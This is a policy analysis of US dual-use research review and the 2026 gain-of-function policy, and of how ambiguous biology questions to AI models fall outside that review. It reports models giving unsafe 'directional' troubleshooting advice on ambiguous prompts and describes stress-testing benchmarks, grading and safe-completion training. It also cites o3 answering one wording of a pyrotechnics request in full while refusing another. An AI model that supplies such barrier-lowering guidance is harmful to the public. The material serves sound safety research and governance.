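# Dual-use research oversight and ambiguous requests to AI models

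## What dual-use review is and what an ambiguous request is

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm to people, agriculture, the environment or national security. For example, an experiment that shows how a virus spreads can help health officials prepare for an outbreak or help someone start one. Universities, funders and governments therefore review certain projects for potential misuse as well as laboratory safety, and try to do so before the work begins. Scientists, students and the general public now also ask technical questions of AI language models such as ChatGPT. Some of these questions could serve a dangerous purpose as easily as an innocent one, and people who work on biosecurity disagree about who, if anyone, should check the answers.

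"Dual use" is a loose term. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, two philosophers of technology, point out that it would cover a kitchen knife. Adding "of concern" narrows it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, adopted a definition of the narrower term in 2007, which *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) reproduces. Roughly, it covers research that, on present knowledge, is reasonably likely to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to cause harm. The word "directly" limits the definition considerably, since almost any finding in microbiology could contribute to harm after enough further steps.

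### Where the idea came from

The American system of review goes back to a 2004 National Academies report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee found no national or international body with the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the experiment took place. Existing rules protected laboratory workers and controlled the possession of certain pathogens, but they did not address what a hostile reader might learn from the research. The committee distinguished the risk that someone might steal a dangerous agent from the risk that someone might use published results or techniques to create a new one.

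The National Academies committee's remedy was a list of seven "experiments of concern", defined by what they would bring about. The list included making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily or escape detection. Researchers already submitted their designs to local biosafety committees, about 400 of which had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The National Academies committee wanted researchers to declare on the submission form whether their project fell under one of the seven headings. The local committee would then clear the project or refer it upward. So from the start the system relied on scientists recognising the problem and declaring it. The National Academies committee wanted to act this early because by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have often described the work to colleagues and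 at conferences.

It was much more reluctant to control publication. It preferred to let scientists and journals govern themselves, because it feared that vague government categories of sensitive information would deter people from useful biodefence work.

In the autumn of 2011, the government asked the NSABB to review two manuscripts on H5N1 influenza, or bird flu. Both research teams had used NIH money to make versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* records that the teams had already submitted both papers for publication, so the review came well after the planning stage, when the 2004 committee had wanted it to happen.

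In December the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes this advice as non-binding and adds that officials were working on a way to give the omitted details to readers with a legitimate need. Board members and others involved called the recommendation a first, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

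It lasted about three months. At the end of March 2012 the board changed its mind after considering revised manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. The members unanimously backed full communication of one paper, by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the other, by Ron Fouchier, subject to some scientific clarifications. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, accepted the advice, saying that the information would help influenza surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Not everyone was satisfied with how the board had reached its decision. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* appeared in the same week that *Nature* published one of the two studies.

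Judging whether biological research is too dangerous to share is hard even under good conditions. A third of the voting members still objected to releasing the Fouchier paper after reading the complete manuscript and hearing the security evidence.

The December compromise also rested on the assumption that the danger lay in the methods and that the conclusions were safe to print. Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, provides terms for questioning this assumption in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In a "data hazard", specific data create the risk, while in an "idea hazard", a general idea creates it without detailed specification. A well-prepared reader may need only the idea, or sometimes only the knowledge that something is possible. Cutting the methods from the H5N1 papers would have reduced the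 data hazard, but every reader would still have learned that the experiment worked.

### Who takes part in review, and what each of them sees

In July 2026 the United States replaced its DURC policies with a policy on what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which is broadly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The term DURC is still in general use, and mostly the same people are involved. The biggest change for them is the paperwork, which the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out in detail.

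The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, sees the most of the work. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the planned work meets or could meet the definition of DGOF research, and attest to that decision in writing. The application names the key personnel and their institutions. After the award, an investigator whose work may have become DGOF research must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

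The institution relies on investigators to bring projects to it. An official certifies, under penalty of law, that each application is truthful. If the investigator thinks the project may qualify, an institutional review entity (IRE) reviews the risks and benefits with the investigator. The IRE is a committee of at least five members with relevant expertise, and institutions without one have until mid-January 2027 to set one up. If the funder is seriously considering the project, the IRE and the investigator also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

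The funder reads the proposal and the attestation, and should catch cases the applicant missed. It sends potential DGOF projects to a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The panel bases its review on the assessment and the plan, and aims to answer within 90 days. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations (declarations that a project raises no such concern).

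Journals come last and have the weakest role. An editor sees a finished manuscript, perhaps with a cover letter describing the precautions, and under the US Government policy "could consider" a stricter review than usual. By this stage, as in 2011, the knowledge already exists, and the only remaining decision is how widely to spread it.

All of these people look at documents prepared for them, but they don't hear the everyday conversations in a laboratory, such as when a student asks an older colleague why an experiment failed and the colleague suggests something to try. The people in the room have always judged those conversations for themselves, and they usually know one another and what the experiment is.

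### The question and the answer

An ambiguous request is one whose wording fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose. For example, a student doing a school science project could ask an AI model, "My results are low, what should I change?", but so could somebody trying to make something dangerous. The ambiguity need not be deliberate, since most people who ask such a question see no reason to explain their purpose.

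AI researchers usually call ambiguous requests "dual-use prompts". Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, define them as prompts that seem legitimate but could be harmful depending on the operational detail. They label prompts from the text alone and admit that classifying intent is fairly subjective. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one underlying task in an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious wording, with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. Four human annotators checked the sets, and their answers confirmed the ambiguous label about 98% of the time. This suggests that people can recognise ambiguous prompts. However, a language model wrote these prompts specifically to be ambiguous, and each set included clearly innocent and clearly malicious versions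 for contrast, which real requests don't come with.

Directional guidance is a kind of answer that gives advice on what to try next or how to read a result, without a full procedure. The word "directional" comes from Aluna Labs, a group that designs stress tests for language models. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group describes failures that are "directional (what to try next, how to interpret a signal, when to escalate)" and claims that existing oversight misses them. The post offers a framing and previews some results but gives no figures.

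Ambiguous requests and directional guidance often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. An ambiguous request need not lead to directional guidance. A model could answer the question about low results by asking what the experiment is, or by explaining in general terms why measurements fall short of expectations. It gives directional guidance only if it recommends a particular change, perhaps based on details from earlier in the conversation. People also often give directional guidance in response to unambiguous questions. Doctoral supervisors, for example, give it every day to students whose projects the university has approved.

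Developers have not treated an answer as safe just because it omits the full procedure. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and troubleshooting and supplying ideas count alongside step-by-step instructions. The policy generally permits high-level or generalised help. Uppaal and colleagues are less comfortable with that allowance. In their tests, a large share of the high-level answers to ambiguous prompts were still graded unsafe, and models stayed safe across all three wordings less often on requests for explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for an outright plan. These results are a reason to take directional guidance seriously, but they do not prove that it is dangerous in biology, because another language model did the grading and biological agents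 were only part of one of the benchmark's seven categories of harm.

Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards partly helps here. A complete protocol resembles a data hazard, and a hint about which approach is promising resembles an idea hazard, but a troubleshooting tip can be narrow and specific, which puts it somewhere between the two. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard." Someone who wants to do harm faces an enormous number of possible routes, so anything that singles out the good ones saves effort, even if every fact involved is already public. Naming a hazard doesn't establish its size, and Bostrom expressly leaves aside how common or serious such harms are.

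### How an exchange with a model differs from a proposal

A review committee and an AI model may deal with the same piece of biology but have very different information about it. The investigator has declared the proposal in the table to be potential DGOF research.

| | Research proposal | Exchange with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Named investigator and key personnel, with their institutions | An account holder, whose name and job the model may not know |
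| Purpose | Stated aims and a signed attestation | Whatever the wording happens to reveal |
| What there is to read | A full proposal, a risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan | Often a sentence or two |
| Time to decide | Up to 90 days for the federal panel, as a target | Seconds |
| Afterwards | Yearly checks and a duty to report changes | No duty to say what came of the advice |

The contrast is smaller when the investigator attests that a proposal raises no concern. That proposal skips the committee work and the federal panel, unless the funder notices something or an audit selects it. Even so, a named person has made a statement, and if it is deliberately false, they and their institution could lose federal funding for up to five years. Someone who types a question into a chat window usually hasn't declared anything they could be held to.

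An exchange with a model is also private, in that no colleague, committee or funder need learn of it. The company that runs the model, however, can study what people ask and could in principle look for patterns. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their models on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from an anonymised sample of real ChatGPT use. But a grader who sees one anonymous prompt at a time has no research plan to judge it against.

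A proposal describes a whole project in one document, whereas a user may spread the same project over many short conversations. Aluna Labs argues that details which seem harmless one by one can add up to a capability. This pattern is hard for a reviewer to judge because an honest student's questions accumulate in the same way over a term.

Oversight could look at the project, the answer, the person asking, or the organisms, equipment and DNA that anyone would need to act on advice. The National Academies committee considered something close to each of these in 2004. It wanted formal review of projects and left publications to scientists and journals. It thought existing law should protect dangerous materials, and it dismissed attempts to control knowledgeable people as impractical, since basic training in microbiology was available almost everywhere. Seven years later, the H5N1 board asked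 for cuts to the text while officials planned special access for approved readers, two of the options the committee had handled most cautiously.

For the question about low results, a university could require that the work behind the question be part of a project it has reviewed. An AI company could check its model's recommendations before the model gives them, or find out who is asking before the model gives a specific reply. Or everyone could leave the conversation unchecked and rely on the suppliers and laboratories that control the materials.

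## What sets off a review under US policy, and what falls outside it

US federal policy requires review for only a small part of life-science research, so a university could not expect every technical question put to an AI model to belong to a reviewed project. The government has changed the trigger, the feature of a project that sends it to review, several times since 2012.

### From a list of agents to a test of consequences

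Under the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014, a project needed assessment if it matched an entry on each of two lists, one of pathogens and toxins and the other of types of experiment. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the example of an experiment to make the Ebola virus more harmful. The same experiment on an unlisted microbe would not have matched both lists.

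Lists are easy to apply because scientists know which organisms they keep, but lists are slow to change. GAO points out that every agent on the DURC list was also a "select agent", which laboratories generally cannot hold without registering with the government. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), health officials expected that adding newly emerged pathogens such as SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to the select agent list would burden the diagnostic and treatment facilities responding to the outbreak with extra reporting and inspections.

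In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, added a trigger for review that did not depend on a list. For the previous three years, the government had withheld funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful. Under the new framework, a funding agency had to refer a proposal to a departmental panel if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Roughly, these are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent, and that could spread uncontrollably and kill many people. The framework excluded naturally occurring viruses, surveillance and vaccine production.

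The May 2024 policy combined the DURC and pandemic rules in one document and extended special review to more studies, though the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as narrower than a 2023 proposal. Experiments that recreate extinct pathogens were to receive the closest scrutiny. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter control since the bird flu experiments, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. A year later, a new administration ordered a replacement, which took fourteen months to arrive.

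That replacement, the policy of 20 July 2026, dropped the list of agents. UCLA (2026), advising its own researchers, notes that the policy as issued applies to all biological agents used in life-science research. The trigger now has two parts, an outcome and a consequence. In general terms, the outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules
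- weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable or better able to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out

The National Academies committee of 2004 would have recognized several of these outcomes. Research that produces one of them sets off a review only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to something like public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. A project that slightly changed the host range of a mild plant virus would produce a listed outcome, but few experts would expect it to cause serious harm.

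The US Government policy then divides research that passes both parts into two tiers. DGOF research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, and no federal agency may fund it. Potential DGOF research "could potentially result" in one of them, and agencies may fund it after a review. The policy defines "has the potential" to cover outcomes that people with relevant expertise would generally expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that an outcome will happen, but technically possible outcomes that are highly unlikely do not count.

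Dual-use review under these policies depends on what an experiment could produce. None of the policies has ever based review on alarming words in a document, although people who discuss AI safeguards sometimes assume they do. A vaccine proposal can mention virulence on every page without meeting the definition of DGOF research, while a proposal that meets it may contain no alarming words. Automated filters do scan text for particular terms, and they make errors of their own.

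The change from lists to consequences means that a newly discovered virus no longer escapes review just because nobody has listed it. The drawback is that investigators, who could once begin by checking an organism's name, must now forecast what an experiment might do and how much harm might follow.

### From the attestation to the penalties

The procedure begins with a written attestation by the investigator, who must consider risks that the policy lists as "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." The institution separately attests that the investigator has answered correctly.

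If the work may qualify, the IRE does an initial risk-benefit analysis, which includes possible harm to society, before the application is submitted. The IRE reports its findings to the funder. The full assessment and the risk mitigation plan follow only if the funder is seriously considering the proposal.

The investigator has to change the experiment so that the prohibited outcome will not occur. The plan's name is slightly misleading because it could suggest a plan for doing dangerous work safely. The policy does ask for safeguards such as better containment or tighter security, but it adds that the document "is not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF research. Similarly, under the 2017 framework, the departmental panel found an influenza proposal acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

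The assessment and the plan then go to the federal panel, the ITPRB, whose members are to come from fields including microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The target for its recommendation is usually 90 days, but 30 for urgent work connected with a declared emergency or national security. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, reads the policy as leaving the final decision to the funder.

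It is unclear how independent the panel will be. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has argued that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. But those agencies are setting up the panel. Reason (2025) had pointed out that public oversight fully outside the funding department, which biosafety advocates consider ideal, would need an act of Congress. The panel still improves on its predecessor in one respect, because the government has to name its members. HHS kept the membership of its 2017 review group secret, partly because staff had received threats, and GAO complained that outsiders could not tell whether the group had the right expertise.

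The panel may audit negative attestations chosen at random, but no more than 25% of them each year. An audit can catch an investigator who described a project honestly but misjudged it, because the evidence is in the proposal. It is much less likely to catch a project that changed after the investigator signed, or an experiment left out of the proposal.

A scientist can lose federal funding for making a false attestation or for failing, even by mistake, to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody anticipated. The government may treat a scientist's violation as a violation by their employer. Grant and contract terms will also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it with false statements.

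The procedure still relies on the investigator to notice at the start that the research may need review, because the funder reads the same proposal. GAO found a comparable weakness in the 2017 framework, under which the departmental panel could review only what a funding agency referred to it.

### Computer work and the information it produces

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that federal advisers on the NSABB had discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2026 policy deals with such work briefly, under the heading of in silico research, meaning research done wholly by computation.

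The policy does not prohibit federally funded research that is purely computational, even if its purpose is to design new forms of biological agents. The exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", which covers research in a country that the government has listed as a concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The policy applies, and specialised review begins, once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent as a result of the computer work, if the agent would fall under either tier of the definition.

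It is less clear whether computational work needs any review before that point. Bioinformatics counts as life-science research, so an investigator who applies for federal money to do it still has to attest. But both tiers cover only "research with a biological agent", and the policy defines an agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one. A computer file does not seem to qualify, so an investigator could truthfully give a negative attestation for a project to design an agent that no federal agency would fund anyone to build. CITI Program also places the boundary at the planned creation or modification of an agent.

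This fits poorly with the rest of the text. Under the policy's definition, significant negative societal consequences "could include an information hazard". Investigators must consider "informational" risks, and a mitigation plan can include controls on how the team shares its findings. The policy therefore recognizes that information can be dangerous in itself, but it covers that danger only when the information comes from work with a biological agent. If a laboratory experiment and a computer model pointed to the same harmful modification, the experiment might be ineligible for funding while the model needed no special review.

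The distinction is defensible because a computer design is a prediction, and predictions in biology often fail. Readers of the H5N1 papers learned that a particular approach had worked in ferrets, which no simulation could have shown as convincingly. Reviewing every computational project would also slow a great deal of harmless research, including vaccine design. This defence weakens as predictions improve, and the policy does not specify how reliable a prediction must be to deserve review.

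For now, the government has chosen to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, through an interagency group that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a ban on funding. The policy sets no deadline for the group's first meeting and gives it no power to stop a project.

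An ordinary exchange with an AI model is further from review than computational research is, since it involves no proposal and the company running the model needs no federal grant to answer. A separate draft policy on laboratory safety (NIH, 2026) would not change this. It would extend biosafety rules from genetic engineering to a broader range of biological hazards, including unmodified disease-causing organisms, but the rules would cover research "in laboratory settings".

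### One suggestion in three places

Suppose somebody asks a model about a stalled project, and the model suggests a different approach. Following the suggestion could give a biological agent one of the seven properties, with serious consequences, but neither the question nor the answer mentions this. Whether this sets off a review depends mainly on where the person works and who funds the work.

**At a federally funded university**, the conversation itself does not trigger a review. A doctoral student who reads the suggestion has no duty under the policy to report it, and the supervisor may never hear of it. Review becomes possible when the suggestion enters the research. If the supervisor writes it into a grant application, the attestation must take it into account. If it changes an already funded project, the supervisor's duty to keep evaluating the work applies. Research that now looks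 like potential DGOF should stop while the supervisor and the IRE do an initial analysis and inform the funder.

An institution that receives federal life-science funds must evaluate all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research once a year. The funding ban does not apply to that private work, so a university might have to report an experiment that it is free to continue.

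The policy is weakest between the time a model suggests an approach and the time someone recognizes the problem. A student might try the new approach one afternoon and mention it at a meeting two weeks later. The annual training that the policy requires could help the student see the problem sooner. But the policy does not require anyone to declare where an idea came from, and an application names only the people and institutions involved, so a reviewer would see a change of method with no sign that a model had proposed it. This may not matter much, since the risk of an experiment is the same whoever thought of it, but the review system will not record how often models suggest risky directions.

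Universities may also handle the same suggestion differently. Gillum and Vogel (2022) observed that US institutions had no standard procedures for internal biosafety review and no standard definition of a biosafety officer, which made it hard to apply federal policy uniformly. Under the 2026 rules, which came after their article, each institution still writes its own procedures for identifying risky work.

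**Private firms** count as research institutions under the policy, and so do sole proprietorships. A biotechnology firm that receives federal life-science funds has broadly the same duties as a university, including duties over its privately funded projects. For a firm without such funds, the policy only "strongly encourages" equivalent oversight, but it also states that ignoring this advice may hurt the firm's chances of later federal funding and contracts. A company hoping to sell vaccines to the government therefore has more reason to comply than one that relies on venture capital, whose research plans nobody in government would routinely see.

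The drafters acknowledged this gap in a footnote, which says that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that an interagency working group will look at privately funded work. GAO has long recommended a single federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories, including private research on pathogens with pandemic potential, but it reported that the government had not created one by December 2025.

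Select agent rules still apply to the firm, because the 2026 policy leaves them in place and they don't depend on funding. If the suggestion involved a listed pathogen, the firm would generally have to register and would face inspections. For an unlisted pathogen, the firm's own managers might be the only people to consider the risk.

For a person at home, the review never begins, because there is no application, institution or IRE. Even the policy's encouragement is addressed to research institutions. The select agent rules would still forbid keeping a listed pathogen in a garage without registration, and a company that sells synthetic DNA might screen an order. Both checks concern materials, so they take effect only when the person tries to obtain something.

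The system therefore scrutinizes people who already work among colleagues and safety officers more closely than outsiders, about whom the authorities know least. There is some reason for this, because a university laboratory has the equipment and skills to act on a suggestion the same week, while most people at home do not. But the system came from concern about what professional laboratories might create or publish, and it does almost nothing about the risk that a model could help an outsider.

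### The dispute over vague wording

Even where review clearly applies, reviewers have struggled to agree on what it covers. GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for interpreting the words "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework. One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not to result, while others would take it to mean that one was certain to. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed that the wording was open to interpretation, but NIH officials said the criteria were well defined. Yet the NIH institute that funds most of this work had written its own guidance, telling staff to err on the side of inclusion when they were unsure.

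Between 2017 and September 2022 the departmental panel received only three proposals, all on influenza and all from that one institute. Few other agencies fund such work, so the low number does not prove that they overlooked relevant projects, but GAO complained that HHS could not be sure they hadn't. GAO recommended a written standard, which HHS had still not produced by the end of 2025.

The 2026 definition of "has the potential" would settle the disagreement GAO described. A "non-trivial likelihood" is lower than "more likely than not", and the policy does not require experts to be highly confident. Reviewers could still disagree, but about low probabilities, such as whether a 2% chance is trivial.

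The most important boundary in the policy, between research that is ineligible for funding and research that needs review, depends on a difference in wording. Ineligibility depends on a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define, while the need for review depends on what "could potentially result". Investigators must also halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which qualifies one possibility with another. ASM (2026), the society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, calls the difference between the two tiers "ambiguous as written". A scientist whose work falls on the wrong side of the boundary loses the project and perhaps other grants.

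The policy opens by describing research whose benefits do not justify its risks, and which nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". But under a footnote to the definition of DGOF, reviewers are to weigh the possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Two committees could therefore agree about what an experiment would produce and still classify it differently, because one expected more benefit from it. 虎嗅网 reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, found the instructions on weighing risks and benefits too broad and potentially confusing.

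Lipsitch had called the 2024 rules "a lot clearer and more specific" than what came before, but he was less impressed by the new ones. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He objects that nobody can yet tell how strict the policy is, and his criticism carries some weight because he wants stricter control of this research.

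Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She also argues that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy partly allows for this, since it excludes highly unlikely outcomes and directs scientists to stop and report when a result surprises them. But they could lose their funding if they fail to recognise the surprise, so a cautious researcher might well choose another topic.

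The US Government announcement describes the same text as a simplification that replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard", and says it is not intended to impede basic or applied research. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy a "paradigm shift" and stresses independent assessment and enforcement. HHS presents it mainly as a promise that taxpayers will not pay for research that endangers them. The claim of simplicity has some merit, because one policy now replaces four earlier documents. But a single standard can still be vague, and none of these statements explains where a substantial risk begins.

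The best evidence of how broad wording works in practice is the suspension that preceded the policy. In 2025 NIH paused 40 projects as possible DGOF research. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous epidemic. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. These cases support the critics' fear that broad language will catch fairly safe work, but they don't show that the final policy will do so, because NIH chose the projects before the July definitions existed and before any independent panel could examine them. The cases also do little to support Gronvall's view of the government's motives.

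Much therefore depends on the guidance that funding agencies were supposed to write. It could give worked examples, say what counts as a substantial risk, or resolve some contradictions in the policy. For example, one passage requires an IRE only at institutions whose research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological research societies, follows the broader version.

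The policy also sets inconsistent deadlines for agency guidance. The implementation section allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026, but the opening section allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The ITPRB was due within 90 days, by 18 October. (虎嗅网 gives 26 October, which is 90 days after the policy's public release on 28 July.) As of early December, there appears to have been no public announcement that the panel exists or that the guidance is ready, although either could have been announced without attracting much notice.

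NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, states that the paused projects will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements, and that the wider suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. Until then, investigators have no working federal panel to report possible problems to.

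## The case for extending review to what models say

Even when the new federal panel is running, it will see only research proposals. A model's advice can change an experiment without appearing in a proposal, so some people who work on AI safety want someone to check the advice as well.

### The "oversight mismatch"

Aluna Labs calls the problem an "oversight mismatch". In the group's view, reviewers under traditional DURC frameworks look for explicit procedures, whereas language models' failures are often directional. For example, a user politely asks a model to sanity-check a process, or to say what it would optimise in a class project, and the model replies with an order of steps, a range of values or a tip for finding the fault. A reviewer looking for protocols would pass all of these replies, because no single one amounts to a protocol.

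The group thinks this matters more now because people increasingly connect models to tools, code and software agents, which can act on a suggestion immediately. It considers biology the most serious case. A biological agent can spread, so one person's mistake can harm the public, and the group believes that models can turn scattered laboratory know-how into clear advice that saves people some trial and error.

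Aluna Labs argues that small gains in finding ideas and fixing problems can materially raise the risk. It accepts that facilities, approvals and training remain obstacles, and it does not claim that a model alone could enable someone to complete dangerous work.

The post cites only two US oversight policies, those of 2012 and 2014. It leaves out the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy, and its newest dated source is from May 2025, so the group probably wrote it before the July 2026 rules existed. The argument depends on assumptions about what reviewers look at, what triggers a review, when it happens, who declares the risk, and who has to take part. The new rules affect each of these differently.

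None of the policies has relied on keywords, so Aluna Labs' premise that ambiguous requests "slip past keyword triggers" is false. If a federally funded scientist plans work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, the plan needs review whether the idea came from a vague hint or a full protocol.

The premise about what reviewers look at still holds. The US Government policy requires institutions to evaluate "proposed or ongoing life sciences research", which does not include an answer in a chat window.

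The group is about half right on timing. The duty to keep evaluating funded work covers a suggestion that changes a project midway, but only if the investigator notices the change. The policy does not require any review between a question to a model and its answer.

The group is also right about who declares the risk, because an investigator who doesn't see where a hint leads can't declare it. A company that develops AI models might count as a "research institution" if it did its own biology research, but answering the public's questions is not obviously biology research. Without federal funds, the company would only be encouraged, not required, to comply.

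Most of the argument therefore holds without its claim about keywords. It shows that nobody in the federal system checks a model's answers, but not that a review modelled on DURC would be the right remedy. The White House science office can consider that question when it reviews the policy, which it must do at least every four years, taking account of risks from new technology.

### Classifying the research, or testing the answers

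Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that generative AI should be classed as DURC. They rewrote each of the NSABB's seven categories of experiment to apply to language models. Making a pathogen more harmful became using a model to make disinformation more persuasive or cyberattacks more effective. Weakening a vaccine became outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking tools. Changing which species a pathogen can infect became copying models cheaply, which widens the range of people who could misuse them.

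They would apply the label to research on powerful generative AI as a whole, without sorting individual questions and answers into dangerous and harmless ones. They don't name a committee to do the classifying. They mention voluntary commitments and industry bodies as options, but doubt whether self-regulation will work where private companies also have to promote their products.

Under the label, developers would test their models for deliberate abuse, have independent people probe them for accidental harm, and publish the results alongside the model. The label would not ban anything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also recommend better training data, hidden watermarks in generated text, and agreed norms for sharing responsibility among everyone from programmers to end users. They warn against filtering too much, since models that avoid every sensitive subject could impoverish their users' language.

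This proposal would apply to developers, whom the 2026 policy mostly leaves alone, but it would do little about ambiguous requests in biology. None of the seven rewritten categories lists help with biological experiments among its harms, even though the framework was borrowed from biology. A developer could do all the recommended testing without checking how its model advises a student with a failed experiment.

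A larger problem, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge, is that DURC policy works by attaching conditions to government grants, while the main AI developers rely on private money. They also recall that earlier guidance asked biologists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage, which was hard to do in practice. The benefits would be even harder to assess for a language model, because nobody designs one for a single purpose. They defend the DURC label partly as a sign that politicians recognise how much generative AI affects society. That sign may be worth having, but it would not change how any model answers a request.

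Aluna Labs begins with the answers. It asks developers to do six things:

1. Test models on deliberately ambiguous requests, and report the failure rate for each kind of framing.
2. Score whether the model names the risk and sets a clear boundary, as well as whether it refuses.
3. Redirect the user from procedural detail to advice on approvals, policy and safer design.
4. Have the model criticise and rewrite its first answer, and publish how much this changes the results.
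5. Publish a list of named failure patterns, so that engineers know what to fix.
6. Support tests that different organisations can share, and publish negative results.

The group also wants funders to make their support depend on such testing. That would supply some of the leverage that Grinbaum and Adomaitis found missing, but only over developers who need their support.

The post illustrates the redirection with a case much like the question about low results. In the first answer, the model tells the user to increase exposure until an effect appears. In the rewritten answer, it declines to advise on the procedure and offers a checklist covering approvals, risk assessment and access controls. This is safer, but a student with a harmless project would learn nothing about why the results were low. An answer that offers safety education but no direct value for the task scores two on the four-point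 helpfulness scale used by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI.

One experiment offers some indirect support for the rewriting step. Uppaal and colleagues took ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed the model each prompt again without its earlier answer, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models, notably OpenAI's GPT-5.4, often recognised that they should limit the answer or refuse, although they hadn't done so the first time. A second look might improve answers like these. Other models more often recommended an unrestricted answer, and rereading is less likely to help a model that doesn't recognise the risk. The experiment did not test rewriting itself, since the models never saw their own drafts.

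### Training a model on the safety of its answers

OpenAI has tried to make the first answer safe. Developers had usually trained models to judge from the question whether the user meant harm, and then to answer in full or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two versions of a question about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information.

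Their alternative is safe-completion training, which focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. It has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a prompt with the relevant safety policy and asks it to reason about the policy before responding. The model can answer in full, give general guidance that stays within the policy, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

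The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. One grading model scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward, *r*, is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

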